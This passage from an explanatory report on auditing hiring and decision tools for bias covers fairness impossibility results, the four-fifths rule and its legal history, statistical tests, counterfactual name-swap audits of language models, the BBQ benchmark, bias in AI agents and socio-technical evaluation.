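They showed that a tool can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates.

The worked example shows why. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, which is 0.5 in group A and 0.2 in group B. Let x be the average score of qualified people and y that of unqualified people, the same in both groups. Then

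0.5x + 0.5y = 0.5

0.2x + 0.8y = 0.2

The only solution is x = 1 and y = 0, which means the tool gives every qualified person a 1 and everyone else a 0. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be identical and other solutions would exist, including the useless one of giving everybody the same score. The theorem applies to any method of producing scores, including a panel of human recruiters.

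### Replies to the impossibility results

One response is to choose the measure according to the harm at stake. Chouldechova thinks demographic parity suits jobs and university places but is hard to justify for predictions of reoffending. She argues that when a high-risk label leads to a penalty, unequal error rates lead directly to unequal punishment. She imagines a judge who gives every high-risk defendant the maximum sentence and everyone else the minimum. Among people who would not reoffend, the gap between the groups' average sentences is the gap in false-positive rates multiplied by the difference between the maximum and minimum sentences. If that difference were a year, ProPublica's figures for COMPAS imply that Black defendants who did not reoffend would serve about 11 weeks longer on average than white defendants who did not reoffend. If a high-risk label led to extra support instead,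 a false positive would do much less damage.

*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* argues that a false-positive rate is a poor guide to a group's welfare, because it depends on who else is in the group. Suppose another 800 people from group B apply for the warehouse job, and the tool rejects them all because they are plainly unqualified. Group B's false-positive rate drops from 10 to 5 per cent, although nobody's treatment has changed. In some circumstances, a developer could lower a group's rate by making the predictions worse. A court using those predictions would then detain people who were unlucky rather than those who were most dangerous. This is a good reason not to make equal error rates a target, though a large gap may still be worth investigating.

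Choosing a metric based on harm also requires deciding whose harm counts. Qualified applicants care most about the true-positive rate, the employer cares about the positive predictive value (PPV), and each group as a whole may care about its share of the jobs.

Another reply is to accept approximate fairness. If 450 members of group B were qualified instead of 200, the same error rates would give an impact ratio of 0.92 and PPVs of 89 and 87 per cent, and few people would object. But Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a tool can come close to all three conditions only if its predictions are close to perfect or the base rates are close to equal. Neither was true of COMPAS. The base rates were only 12 points apart, but the false-positive rate was nearly twice as high for Black defendants as for white ones.

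A more radical reply is to question the base rates themselves. For COMPAS, "reoffending" meant a new arrest, which also depends on where the police patrol. In hiring, "qualified" often means that a past supervisor gave someone a good rating. Suppose 500 people in each group can do the job, but biased ratings recognise only 200 of those in group B. The tool selects 160 of those 200. If it cannot tell the other 300 from unqualified applicants, it selects 30 of them. Measured against the biased ratings, its true-positive rate for group B is 80 per cent, the same as for group A, but the real rate is 190 out of 500, or 38 per cent.

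If the real base rates are equal, the theorems no longer rule out a fair tool, but an auditor rarely has a better measure of who is qualified than the label in doubt. Selection rates do not use that label, so they are worth reporting even when the auditor prefers another test. Real base rates can also differ, for example because one group went to worse schools, and in that case better labels will not remove the conflict.

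### How much of a gap could be chance

Suppose the tool selects 20 of 40 men and 15 of 40 women. The selection rates are 50 and 37.5 per cent, so the impact ratio is 0.75. If the tool had selected one more woman, the ratio would have been 0.80 and it would have passed the four-fifths rule.

Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a gap at least this large, in either direction, if selection had nothing to do with sex. Here that probability is about 37 per cent, so the result is weak evidence that selection was related to sex. According to Raghavan and Kim, US courts have used this test and the similar chi-squared test, with a conventional cutoff of 10, 5 or 1 per cent for calling a result statistically significant.

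Now suppose the tool selects 2,000 of 4,000 men and 1,500 of 4,000 women. The impact ratio is again 0.75, but the probability of a gap this large arising by chance is far below one in a billion. A 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of true ratios reasonably compatible with the data, runs from about 0.45 to 1.24 for the small sample and from 0.71 to 0.79 for the large one. The small sample is therefore compatible with either serious discrimination against women or a moderate advantage for them. These intervals account only for chance, not for mistakes about who belongs to which group.

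Raghavan and Kim make the same point with two firms that each hire 30 per cent of male applicants and 20 per cent of female applicants. One firm has 100 applicants of each sex and the other has 10. Raghavan and Kim rightly call the larger firm's gap more meaningful, but even that gap is not statistically significant at the common 5 per cent level, because a chi-squared test gives a p-value of about 0.10.

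The four-fifths rule takes no account of chance variation. If 40 men and 40 women apply and a tool gives each applicant a 50 per cent chance of selection, one sex's selection rate will be less than 0.8 of the other's in about a third of audits. If the true ratio is 0.75, the tool will still pass nearly four audits in ten. *An Analysis of the EEOCC “Four-Fifths” Rule* found in 1979 that the rule produces many false positives and false negatives.

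A significance test has the opposite weakness, because it will detect a trivial difference if the sample is large enough. With 100,000 applicants per group, selection rates of 50 and 49 per cent differ by far more than chance would explain, but the impact ratio is 0.98. Auditors should therefore publish the ratio, the test result and the number of people in each group, as Galdón-Clavell did for the Barcelona employment agency. For jobs paying over €24,000, the audit reports a ratio of 0.83 for women, which passes the four-fifths rule, but with so many records the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance.

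### Small groups and combinations of traits

A tool can select men and women at the same rate, and Black and white people at the same rate, but still select Black women at a different rate from Black men. Suppose 100 people apply from each of four groups, and the tool selects 60 white men, 40 white women, 40 Black men and 60 Black women. The selection rate is 50 per cent for each sex and for each race. But white women have an impact ratio of 0.67 compared with white men, and so do Black men compared with Black women. Researchers call groups defined by a combination of traits intersectional groups.

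Auditors who look for these disparities soon find that their samples are too small. With 40 applicants per group and selection rates near 50 per cent, a gap must be about 22 percentage points to be statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. With 4,000 per group, about 2 points is enough. Ferrara argues that audits with a fixed threshold raise false alarms about small groups and miss real disparities in large ones.

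Ferrara's alternative chooses the test according to the size of the group. For large groups, it uses a Wald test, which divides the observed gap by the error expected from sampling. For small groups, where the Wald test's approximation is unreliable, it uses a Bayesian analysis, which gives a range of plausible gaps. The method also calculates the smallest disparity that an audit could have detected in a group of that size. This is useful because companies tend to present "no significant difference" as proof of fairness, when it may only mean that few people applied.

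Small groups can still provide evidence if the gap is large. In Barcelona, the agency shortlisted about 3.5 per cent of the 285 entries for non-binary candidates, compared with 11.9 per cent of those for men. Under Fisher's test, this gap is unlikely to have arisen by chance, but Galdón-Clavell treats the result as only indicative because the sample is too small to show how large the disadvantage is.

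Testing many groups also makes false alarms more likely. An auditor who runs 20 independent tests at the 5 per cent level on a fair tool has a 64 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. Auditors can reduce this risk by deciding which combinations matter most before seeing the data, or by checking any surprising result against a new batch of applicants.

### Cutoffs and totals that hide disparities

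Many tools only produce scores, and someone else sets the cutoff. The impact ratio can depend heavily on that cutoff. Suppose both groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width, but group B's average is 0.3 standard deviations lower. If an employer sets a cutoff that admits 90 per cent of group A to interviews, it will interview about 84 per cent of group B, a ratio of 0.93. If the cutoff admits only the top 10 per cent of group A, the employer will interview less than 6 per cent of group B, a ratio of 0.57. A seller could truthfully report the 0.93 ratio to an employer who will use the stricter cutoff.

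Auditors can guard against this by repeating the calculation at every cutoff an employer might plausibly use. Some critics of ProPublica said its cutoff for "high risk" was too low and should have been a score of 7 instead of about 4. Chouldechova tested the whole range of cutoffs and found substantial gaps in error rates at 7 as well.

Measuring rejections instead of selections can also change how large a disparity appears. If a tool selects 98 per cent of group A and 90 per cent of group B, the impact ratio is 0.92, well above the usual 0.8 threshold, but people in group B are five times as likely to be rejected.

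Totals can hide disparities in the same way. In the Barcelona data, women made up 51.5 per cent of registered candidates and 49.8 per cent of those hired, which is not a significant difference. Galdón-Clavell then divided the shortlisting records by type of job:

| Type of job | Women's shortlisting rate relative to men's |
|---|---|
| Under €15,000 | 1.01 |
| €15,000 to €24,000 | 0.79 |
| Over €24,000 | 0.83 |
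| Part-time | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 0.76 |

The disadvantage was greatest in full-time and better-paid work. The records do not include candidates' skills or experience, so they cannot show whether the platform, the agency's staff or differences between candidates caused the disadvantage.

Combining results across jobs can also produce a gap that doesn't exist within any one job. Suppose a firm selects 60 per cent of applicants for warehouse jobs and 20 per cent for office jobs, regardless of sex. If 80 of 100 men apply to the warehouse and 80 of 100 women apply to the office, with the rest applying to the other job, the firm selects 52 men and 28 women. Women's overall selection rate is 0.54 times men's because most women applied for the jobs with the lower selection rate. Whether this gap is fair depends on why so few women applied to the warehouse, which may be worth investigating if the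 firm's adverts show only men.

### The four-fifths rule and the law

The 0.8 threshold is much older than hiring software. Thomas (2009), in *Shortcomings of the 80% Rule*, traces it to a panel of 32 professionals that California's Fair Employment Practice Commission assembled in 1971. The commission published the threshold in 1972, and four federal agencies, including the EEOC and the Department of Justice, adopted it in their 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures.

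Raghavan and Kim explain that the agencies wanted a practical way to decide which employers to investigate. If a test had an adverse impact, the guidelines expected the employer to conduct an expensive study to prove that the test was a valid measure of fitness for the job. Otherwise, the employer could skip the study. The threshold therefore mattered a great deal to employers, even though the agencies called it a rule of thumb.

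The guidelines also contain exceptions (EEOC, 2024). A smaller gap may count as adverse impact if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", or if the employer discouraged members of the group from applying. A larger gap may not count if the numbers are small, or if a recruitment drive brought in an unusual pool of candidates. When an employer keeps no records, the agencies may infer adverse impact if a group is underrepresented in the job. If the whole hiring process shows no adverse impact, the agencies will not usually examine its separate stages.

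In a Title VII case, an impact ratio is at most evidence for the first step, in which the plaintiff must show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. Courts have never treated the ratio as the definition of discrimination. The employer can respond that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. If that defense succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact. The Supreme Court said in 1988 that the four-fifths rule had not provided "more than a rule of thumb for the courts", and Raghavan and Kim cite appeals courts that took the same view. Judges have found disparate impact with ratios above 0.8 and rejected claims with ratios below it.

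The choice of comparison group can matter as much as the ratio. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins, McKenna and Chen, 2022) gives the example of women firefighters in Brooklyn. An expert could compare their numbers with the women in Brooklyn or in all of New York City, and the right choice depends on the facts of the case.

They mainly criticise computer scientists, who turned the rule into a formula called "disparate impact" and built it into popular fairness software. The formula compares a minority with the majority, whereas the guidelines compare each group with the one that has the highest selection rate. Suppose a tool selects 50 per cent of the majority, 70 per cent of one minority and 45 per cent of another. Under the formula, the 45 per cent group has a ratio of 0.90 and passes. Under the guidelines, its ratio is 0.64 and it fails.

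The guidelines may not last. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), the Justice Department opinion of 9 June, argues that the guidelines push employers to make decisions by race to avoid statistical gaps. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC then planned to rescind its interpretive rules in the guidelines in November 2026, effective January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal went to the White House for review.

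Rescinding the EEOC's guidance would remove the rule's official source but not the three-step test, which is in the statute. The opinion also accepts statistics as one kind of evidence of intentional discrimination. Employers therefore still have reason to calculate their selection rates, and Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) cautions them against reading the opinion as permission to stop.

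## Testing language models and AI agents for bias

The CV tool in the earlier examples only scores applicants. An employer can now instead paste applications into a general-purpose language model, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and ask which applicants look best.

### Why general-purpose models are harder to audit

To calculate a selection rate, an auditor has to know whom the system selected. A language model may respond to an application with three paragraphs of praise and one reservation, and the auditor must decide whether that counts as a favourable outcome. Some tasks involve no selection. Armstrong, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Silicon Ceiling*, had one of OpenAI's GPT models write CVs for people with different names, and the content varied with the name. A weaker CV could keep someone from getting a job, but an impact ratio would not measure that harm.

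The same model may also assess loan applications, draft a landlord's letters and advise people on what salary to ask for, and a good result in one use is weak evidence about the others. Language models recommended more denials and higher interest rates for Black mortgage applicants than for otherwise identical white ones, according to Public Citizen's *Study finds large language models produce racial disparities in mortgage lending*. By contrast, most of the recent models in the hiring studies below slightly favoured Black applicants or treated Black and white applicants alike.

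For this reason, *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) recommends that developers of general-purpose models test them under varied conditions and disclose what they know, instead of meeting a standard such as the four-fifths rule. People who know the context can then judge fairness later. The warehouse operator knows the context, so if it uses a model to choose whom to interview, an auditor can calculate selection rates for that use as for any other tool.

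The results also depend on how the employer words the request. Even with identical wording, a model's answers may vary from one time to the next, because its output is normally partly random.

### A counterfactual test, step by step

Auditors can avoid some of these problems by picking one use of the model and running a counterfactual test, in which the inputs differ only in signs of group membership. *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2025) does this with applications for teaching jobs in a large Texas school district.

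The 2024 preprint of *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* first compared the ratings that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 gave to real applicants. Black and Hispanic applicants did better than white applicants if only the top rating of 5 counted as success. White applicants did better if a 4 was enough, and the groups were nearly equal if a 3 was enough. These estimates were imprecise, and even a precise gap could have reflected differences in qualifications, which a counterfactual test holds constant.

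The auditor begins by building matched files. Gaebler and colleagues obtained 1,373 applications through a public records request and kept the 801 that included both a CV and a video interview, which they transcribed with software. They removed names, titles, pronouns, any mention of a husband or wife, and colleges, since a women's college or a historically Black university would reveal an applicant's gender or race. Then they made eight versions of each file, one for a man and one for a woman from each of four groups (Asian, Black, Hispanic and white), for a total of 6,408 files.

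Auditors next choose names. They use names partly because models often refuse to answer when the instructions state a person's race outright, as *What's in a Name?* (2024) discusses. A single name might also suggest an age or a social class, so Gaebler and colleagues took 20 pairs of first and last names for each group from North Carolina's voter file. To check that the names worked, they asked the models to state each applicant's race and gender. In most cases, more than 90 per cent of the answers matched the intended group.

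Including a CV with no name helps auditors interpret differences between names. If they compare only two names, they can measure the difference in scores but can't tell whether the model rewarded one name or penalised the other. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) included a nameless CV and found that some models scored named CVs lower than the nameless one, while others scored them higher.

The auditor then submits every file with the same instructions. In the Wharton study, the model had to write a paragraph on the applicant's strengths and weaknesses, rate professionalism, experience and fit from 1 to 5, and give a final rating from 1 to 5 on whether to hire. In early trials, ratings of the same application varied randomly by around half a point. Gaebler and colleagues calculated that their full experiment was large enough to detect a gap of a tenth of a point despite this noise. They also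 repeated it with four rewordings of the instructions, produced by having GPT-4 translate the text into a foreign language and back.

### Estimating the gap and its uncertainty

Bias is simplest to calculate when the model answers yes or no. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) asked 14 models whether to advance fictitious applicants for real entry-level jobs to a phone interview. Each model assessed 24,024 pairs of profiles that differed only in whether the applicant's name was distinctively Black or distinctively white.

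Only pairs with different answers contribute to the gap. GPT-3.5 Turbo said yes to the white name and no to the Black one in 953 pairs, and did the reverse in 443. The gap is therefore

(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points

in favour of white names, almost the same as Kline and colleagues found among large US employers.

If names made no difference, the two counts should be about equal. McNemar's test measures how far apart they are:

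(|953 − 443| − 1)² / (953 + 443) ≈ 186

Anything above 3.84 is significant at the 5 per cent level, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

The pairs are not fully independent, however, because four of them respond to each job advert. An unusual advert could affect all four, so treating them as unrelated would make the estimate look too certain. Gao and colleagues therefore drew 2,000 new samples of the original size, picking whole adverts at random with replacement, and recalculated the gap for each. The middle 95 per cent of the results ran from 1.82 to 2.43 points. Gaebler and colleagues made a similar adjustment for the eight versions of each real application.

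Missing answers can also distort the comparison. In the Wharton study, Mixtral 8x7B, a model from the French company Mistral, failed to give a usable rating for 25.7 per cent of files. Gaebler and colleagues found that it failed 6.3 percentage points more often for Asian than for white applicants. An auditor who drops such files may be comparing different sets of applications.

### What the Wharton study found

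The published study covered 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, all available by July 2024. On average, the models rated women above men, and Asian, Black and Hispanic applicants above white ones. The gaps were small, within about 0.2 standard deviations. If an employer hired everyone above a given rating, hiring rates would differ between groups by a few percentage points. The difference would be largest if the employer hired only applicants rated 5.

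The pattern persisted in GPT-3.5 when the researchers reworded the instructions, left out the interviews, or told the model to follow federal anti-discrimination guidance. It also persisted when they replaced the racially diverse Texas district with a mostly white one in West Virginia. Gaebler and colleagues suspect that the cause is post-training, the stage at which developers adjust a model's behaviour, partly to remove bias, but they did not test this. Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *The Complexities of Auditing Large Language Models* warns against treating the result as a "fairness fix", because it may be an overcorrection. White men whom a model rates lower because of their names also have a legitimate complaint.

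A test on names does not detect proxies such as employment gaps, which remain when the names are hidden. When Gaebler and colleagues removed names, pronouns and other obvious clues from the real applications, the impact ratios hardly changed. A simple statistical model could still predict applicants' race and gender quite accurately from the remaining text.

### Why the University of Washington study found the opposite

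In October 2024 the University of Washington (2024) announced that three language models had favoured white-associated names "85% of the time" when ranking CVs. The finding comes from *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024), which measured something different from the Wharton study it seems to contradict.

| | Gaebler and colleagues | Wilson and Caliskan |
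|---|---|---|
| Models | 11 models that write answers | 3 embedding models built on Mistral 7B |
| Documents | 801 real applications for teaching jobs | 554 CVs and 571 job adverts in nine occupations |
| Signs of group | Full names, titles and pronouns | First names, all with the surname Williams |
| Task | Rate one applicant from 1 to 5 | Find the 10 per cent of CVs closest to an advert |
| Measure | Average gap in ratings | Share of 27 tests with a significant gap |
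| Result | Women and minority applicants slightly ahead | White names ahead in 85.1 per cent of tests |

An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings, which lets a search tool find the CVs closest to a job advert. Such a model may be adequate for a first sift of thousands of CVs, but it doesn't write text or give reasons, and it follows only simple instructions.

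The 85 per cent figure is a share of statistical tests, not of hiring decisions. Wilson and Caliskan ran one test for each model in each occupation to see whether the selected CVs included significantly more white or Black names. The figure therefore measures how consistently the models favoured white names, but not how strongly. In tests comparing men's and women's names, the models favoured men's in 51.9 per cent and women's in 11.1 per cent. They favoured white men's names over Black men's in all 27 tests comparing those groups.

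The choice of names also had a large effect. In the main experiment, the white names were about 5.5 times as common in a large collection of text as the Black names, to reflect the sizes of the two populations. When Wilson and Caliskan used equally common names instead, the result reversed, with Black names ahead in 51.9 per cent of tests and white names in 22.2 per cent. Both choices are defensible, because more common white names resemble what an employer would see, while equally common names help to separate race from familiarity. But the reversal makes it hard to attribute the 85 per cent to race alone. *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* (2025), the pair's later summary for the Brookings Institution, repeats the figure without mentioning the reversal.

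The study is now mainly of historical interest because its models derive from a small model released in 2023. Companies still use embedding models, though, and newer ones also contain the information that makes bias possible. *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment* (2026) tested nine, including two from OpenAI, and found substantial information about gender in all of them. Deleting explicit references to gender from the biographies did not fully remove this information.

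### Newer models, and one model with three results

The 14 models that Gao and colleagues tested date from May 2023 to April 2026. Only GPT-3.5 Turbo significantly favoured white names or men's names. Every later model either favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 percentage points, or had no significant racial gap. Ten of the twelve later models with gender results favoured women. The table gives five examples in percentage points, where a positive figure means the model favoured white or male names.

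| Model | White minus Black | Men minus women |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | −0.14 | +0.11 |

Neither gap for GPT-5.4 mini is statistically significant. Gao and colleagues suggest that post-training first pushed models past neutrality and then, as the methods improved, back towards it. The figures for OpenAI's models fit this explanation, but the evidence for the earlier period comes from a single model. Gao and colleagues also switched off the GPT-5 models' step-by-step reasoning, which an employer might leave on.

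Three of these studies tested GPT-3.5, with conflicting results. It favoured minority applicants when Gaebler and colleagues asked it to rate long teaching applications, and white applicants when Gao and colleagues asked for a yes or no on short profiles. In *You Gotta be a Doctor, Lin* (2024), it had to choose among names for 40 occupations, and white women's names came first in 28. The researchers may have used different versions of the model, but the tasks also differed greatly. An employer can't rely on a published result for GPT-3.5 without checking that the task resembles its own.

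### Question-answering benchmarks

Counterfactual tests take work to build for each use, so developers often rely on ready-made benchmarks. A widely used one is the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ), a large set of multiple-choice questions about situations in which a stereotype suggests an answer. An item about age might look like this:

> A 25-year-old and a 72-year-old were at a shop, asking for help with a new phone. Who found the phone confusing?
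>
> (a) The 25-year-old (b) The 72-year-old (c) Not enough information

The right answer is (c). Another version adds that the older customer used to design phones and the younger one had never owned one, which makes (a) correct. The ambiguous version tests whether the model falls back on a stereotype when it lacks evidence, and the longer version tests whether a stereotype overrides the evidence. Other versions ask instead who found the phone easy, to catch a model that always picks the same person.

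Suppose a model answers 1,000 ambiguous questions and correctly chooses "not enough information" in 900. In the other 100, it picks the stereotyped person 80 times. Doubling the stereotyped share of those 100 answers (0.8) and subtracting one gives 0.6. A result of zero would mean that the model picked the stereotyped person in half of its errors. Multiplying 0.6 by the error rate of 0.1 gives a final bias score of 0.06.

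### Does the score predict harm?

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. BBQ measures whether a model relies on stereotypes in short reading questions. Anyone who treats a low bias score as evidence that the model will be fair to job applicants is assuming that the two are correlated.

A model with a low bias score on BBQ may not treat real job applicants equally. A model can do well on the ambiguous questions by learning to answer "not enough information", but an employer who wants 20 names out of 300 will not accept that answer. Models may also avoid openly stating stereotypes but still make choices that follow them. Bai, Wang and colleagues found this in word-association and decision tasks in *Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models Still Form Biased Associations*. A better check on BBQ would be to score several models and see whether those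 with lower bias scores also treat real applicants more equally.

Hiring experiments have a similar weakness, because a recruiter usually reviews the model's recommendations. In a survey cited by the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), 80 per cent of organisations with AI hiring tools said they did not reject anyone without human review. A careful recruiter could correct a biased ranking. In the study, 528 people chose among equally plausible white and non-white candidates with advice from a biased AI. They mostly followed the AI's advice unless the bias was obvious. A gap in a model's recommendations may therefore carry over into hiring decisions, but the size of the gap in those decisions will depend on the people using the model.

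### What AI companies disclose

Developers publish safety test results for a new model in a system card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), dated 1 September, covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. About seven of its more than 200 pages concern bias and integrity. They cover political even-handedness, the BBQ bias benchmark and election integrity, the same three subjects as in Anthropic's June card. The card lists no separate test of hiring, lending or housing decisions, and its executive summary gives no specific result on bias.

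OpenAI has published a separate test of political bias in its older GPT-5, using 500 prompts. Windows Central's *OpenAI says GPT‑5 cuts political bias* reports a 30 per cent reduction and notes that OpenAI admits the industry has no agreed definition of political bias. It is reasonable to test the political views of a chatbot that many people ask about the news. But political bias is different from discrimination against protected groups, and an employer could not use either company's political results to judge whether a model would treat female applicants fairly.

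### Bias in AI agents

An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks for someone, such as booking travel or shopping. It makes many small choices that the user may never see. For example, an agent might book a cheap flight with two stops because it assumed from the user's name that they had little money.

Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, looked for bias in everyday decisions. They took 268 activities from a US government survey of how people spend their time and paired each with race, gender identity and political ideology, which gave 804 combinations. For each combination, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 wrote a scenario with two reasonable options, such as giving a feverish child medicine or calling a nurse. The model then played 20 fictional people from each group and chose an option for each person. The researchers calculated the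 share of each group that chose a given option and measured the gap between the highest and lowest shares.

With only 20 characters per group, large differences arise by chance. If six racial groups all chose by tossing a coin, the highest and lowest would typically be about 28 percentage points apart. Alexander and colleagues therefore kept only statistically significant differences, but they let the model replace a failed scenario up to three times. With four attempts at the 5 per cent level, chance alone would produce false alarms in up to about 19 per cent of combinations, or roughly 150. They found 506 cases, far more than chance would explain.

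Some patterns recurred across unrelated scenarios. Non-binary characters tended to choose privacy, and all of them walked to a quieter, more distant toilet instead of using the crowded one nearby. Only 25 per cent of very conservative characters completed the census online, while everyone in the other political groups did. Native American and Pacific Islander characters often preferred informal contact to apps and forms. If a real agent made the same assumption about a user, it might phone a clinic instead of booking online, leaving the user with fewer records to support a later complaint.

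The researchers reran 306 of the cases on Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max. The groups' choices followed a similar order in 92.8 per cent of these cases with Gemini and 94.1 per cent with Qwen. But the reruns used the same scenarios and characters, so any stereotype written into a character's background would have carried over. The researchers deliberately searched for disparities, so 506 out of 804 is not an estimate of how common they are. The study's agents were also told whom to play, while real agents usually have to infer a user's race or politics.

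To learn which disparities people would investigate first, Alexander and colleagues recruited 500 US adults online and showed them two cases at a time from the set of 306. The participants made 8,010 choices about which case more urgently needed a review for bias. They barely agreed with one another, making the same choice in 52.9 per cent of repeated comparisons, where chance would give 50. But when the researchers combined the choices into a ranking, 70 cases were clearly higher or lower priority, compared with about 17 when they shuffled the choices at random.

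The top case was about socialising before a job interview, and the bottom one was about extending a child's bedtime reading. Participants prioritised high-stakes decisions and cases in which every member of a group made the same choice. The size of the disparity mattered only for political ideology, and only modestly.

Cases about gender identity ranked lowest overall. One in which every non-binary character made their own name tag instead of taking a printed one ranked 276th out of 306. Participants' written explanations suggest that this was because they often dismissed differences that seemed realistic. When female characters were more likely to sound an outdoor siren at a stranger, one participant objected that this made women look frightened, while another thought it was what a woman would do. The researchers recommend recording such disagreements alongside the ranking and recruiting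 reviewers from the groups that the cases portray.

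## Evaluating an AI system together with the people and organisation around it

A counterfactual test can show that a model gives two matched applicants the same rating, but not that a recruiter will treat them the same. Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply through the CV tool, and it recommends 50 of each. Recruiters interview 45 of the recommended men but only 35 of the recommended women, because some recruiters assume that women won't want night shifts. The tool's impact ratio is 1, but the hiring process's is 0.78. Socio-technical evaluation examines an AI system together with its users, the people it affects and the institutions around it, so it would cover the recruiters' choices as well as the tool's scores.

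### Five abstraction errors

Computer scientists learn to treat a component as a box with inputs and outputs and to ignore whatever surrounds it. This habit, called abstraction, lets them reuse code for many purposes. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) argue that abstraction does not work for fairness, because fairness is a property of a court or a hiring process and not of the software inside it. They describe five errors that result from abstracting in this way.

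| Error | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | The evaluation leaves out people who help to decide the outcome | A risk score treats defendants equally, but judges follow it only for some of them |
| Portability | Developers reuse a tool in a setting that it does not suit | A court adopts a risk score built for a place with different laws and policing |
| Formalism | A formula replaces the full meaning of fairness | An employer passes the four-fifths rule but fires someone because of her race |
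| Ripple effect | The tool changes how people around it behave | Judges who see risk scores every day start to care less about rehabilitation |
| Solutionism | Nobody asks whether the problem needs software | A court buys a tool to predict missed hearings when paying bus fares might prevent them |

The framing error matters especially to auditors. A vendor may promise that racial disparity will stay below a certain figure if a court uses the recommended cutoffs. But judges usually receive the score as advice. If they often overrule it, they are in effect using a different cutoff, and if they overrule it more often for one race than another, the disparity may exceed the promised figure. An auditor who wants to know whether defendants get equal treatment has to study the judges' decisions as well as the score.

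The formalism error would remain even if everyone agreed on a metric. It is illegal to dismiss a worker because of her race but legal to dismiss her for theft, even though the outcome is the same. People also continue to disagree about what counts as discrimination, and software with a built-in definition commits its users to one side.

Ripple effects are harder to foresee. Selbst and colleagues describe a study of two hospitals that acquired CT scanners. Radiologists and technicians there were already competing for authority, and they began to fight over who could run the machine and interpret its images, which the scanner's designers presumably did not anticipate.

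Selbst and colleagues rely on argument and earlier case studies, so they show how these errors can arise but not how common they are. However, some of the hiring experiments fit their account. GPT-3.5 favoured different groups in different hiring tasks, as one would expect from the portability error, and people who received advice from a biased AI mostly followed it.

### Capability, human interaction and systemic impact

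In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind propose organising evaluation into three layers, each adding more context. They borrowed the idea from safety engineering. Engineers used to test each part of a machine and add up the results, but they found that this did not work for complex systems, which can cause accidents even when every part does its job.

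| Layer | A question about the CV tool | Main methods |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Does it give equally qualified men and women the same score? | Benchmarks, human labelling of outputs, adversarial tests, checks of training data |
| Human interaction | Do recruiters trust it too much? | Behavioural experiments, user studies, monitoring of real use |
| Systemic impact | Who finds work in the region once many employers use it? | Pilots and staged releases, impact assessments, population statistics, forecasts |

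Almost everything in the previous two sections belongs to the capability layer. To evaluate the human interaction layer, researchers need human participants. They can run a controlled experiment, or watch how recruiters use the tool in practice, which may differ from what its designers intended. Some effects take months to appear. A recruiter might check every recommendation in the first week and hardly any by the end of the year, so a single laboratory session would overstate how much recruiters check.

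At the systemic layer, AI systems can have effects that no single employer could detect. Suppose ten warehouses each reject 70 per cent of applicants. If they judge independently, an average applicant has a 3 per cent chance of rejection by all ten. If they all use the same CV tool with the same settings, 70 per cent of applicants get ten rejections. Every warehouse could report the same selection rates and impact ratios in both cases, but the shared tool would leave many more people without any job offer. Researchers would need data on applicants across employers to detect this.

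Evaluators can work on the three layers in any order or all at once. A system may do well in one layer and badly in another. In Weidinger and colleagues' example of misinformation, tests can measure how often a chatbot gets facts wrong, but whether people believe the errors depends partly on how the product labels its answers, and whether public knowledge suffers depends partly on whether people have other sources to check.

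### Field trials and monitoring

Weidinger and colleagues recommend studying systems in the places where people use them, such as hospitals and police units. They also list pilot studies and staged releases among the ways to measure systemic impact. If the warehouse operator wanted to know whether the CV tool changes who gets hired, it could choose half of its sites at random to use the tool and let the others recruit as before. It would then compare who got interviews, who got jobs and who was still employed six months later. Assigning whole sites is better than assigning individual applicants, because the tool ranks applicants for the same job against one another, and a recruiter who is used to the tool may also judge those assessed without it differently.

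Such a trial can show that the tool caused a change, which records alone rarely can, but it may require more interviews than a small employer will ever hold. Suppose women get 45 per cent of interviews at the sites without the tool. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall to 40 per cent, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the operator would need about 1,500 interviews in each half of the trial, and more if sites differ greatly from one another.

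A trial also exposes real applicants to a tool that may discriminate. The operator could limit this risk by testing the tool on invented CVs first, then introducing it at a few sites at a time and stopping the rollout if women's share of interviews falls. The operator can use the sites that don't have the tool yet as a comparison.

After the trial, the operator can keep monitoring selection rates. Monitoring is cheaper than a trial and can continue for as long as the tool is in use, but a change in the rates might be due to a new manager or a different mix of applicants. Selection rates may also look equal when few women apply, and only a comparison with data on the local labour force would show that women are underrepresented among applicants.

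### How often anyone measures each layer

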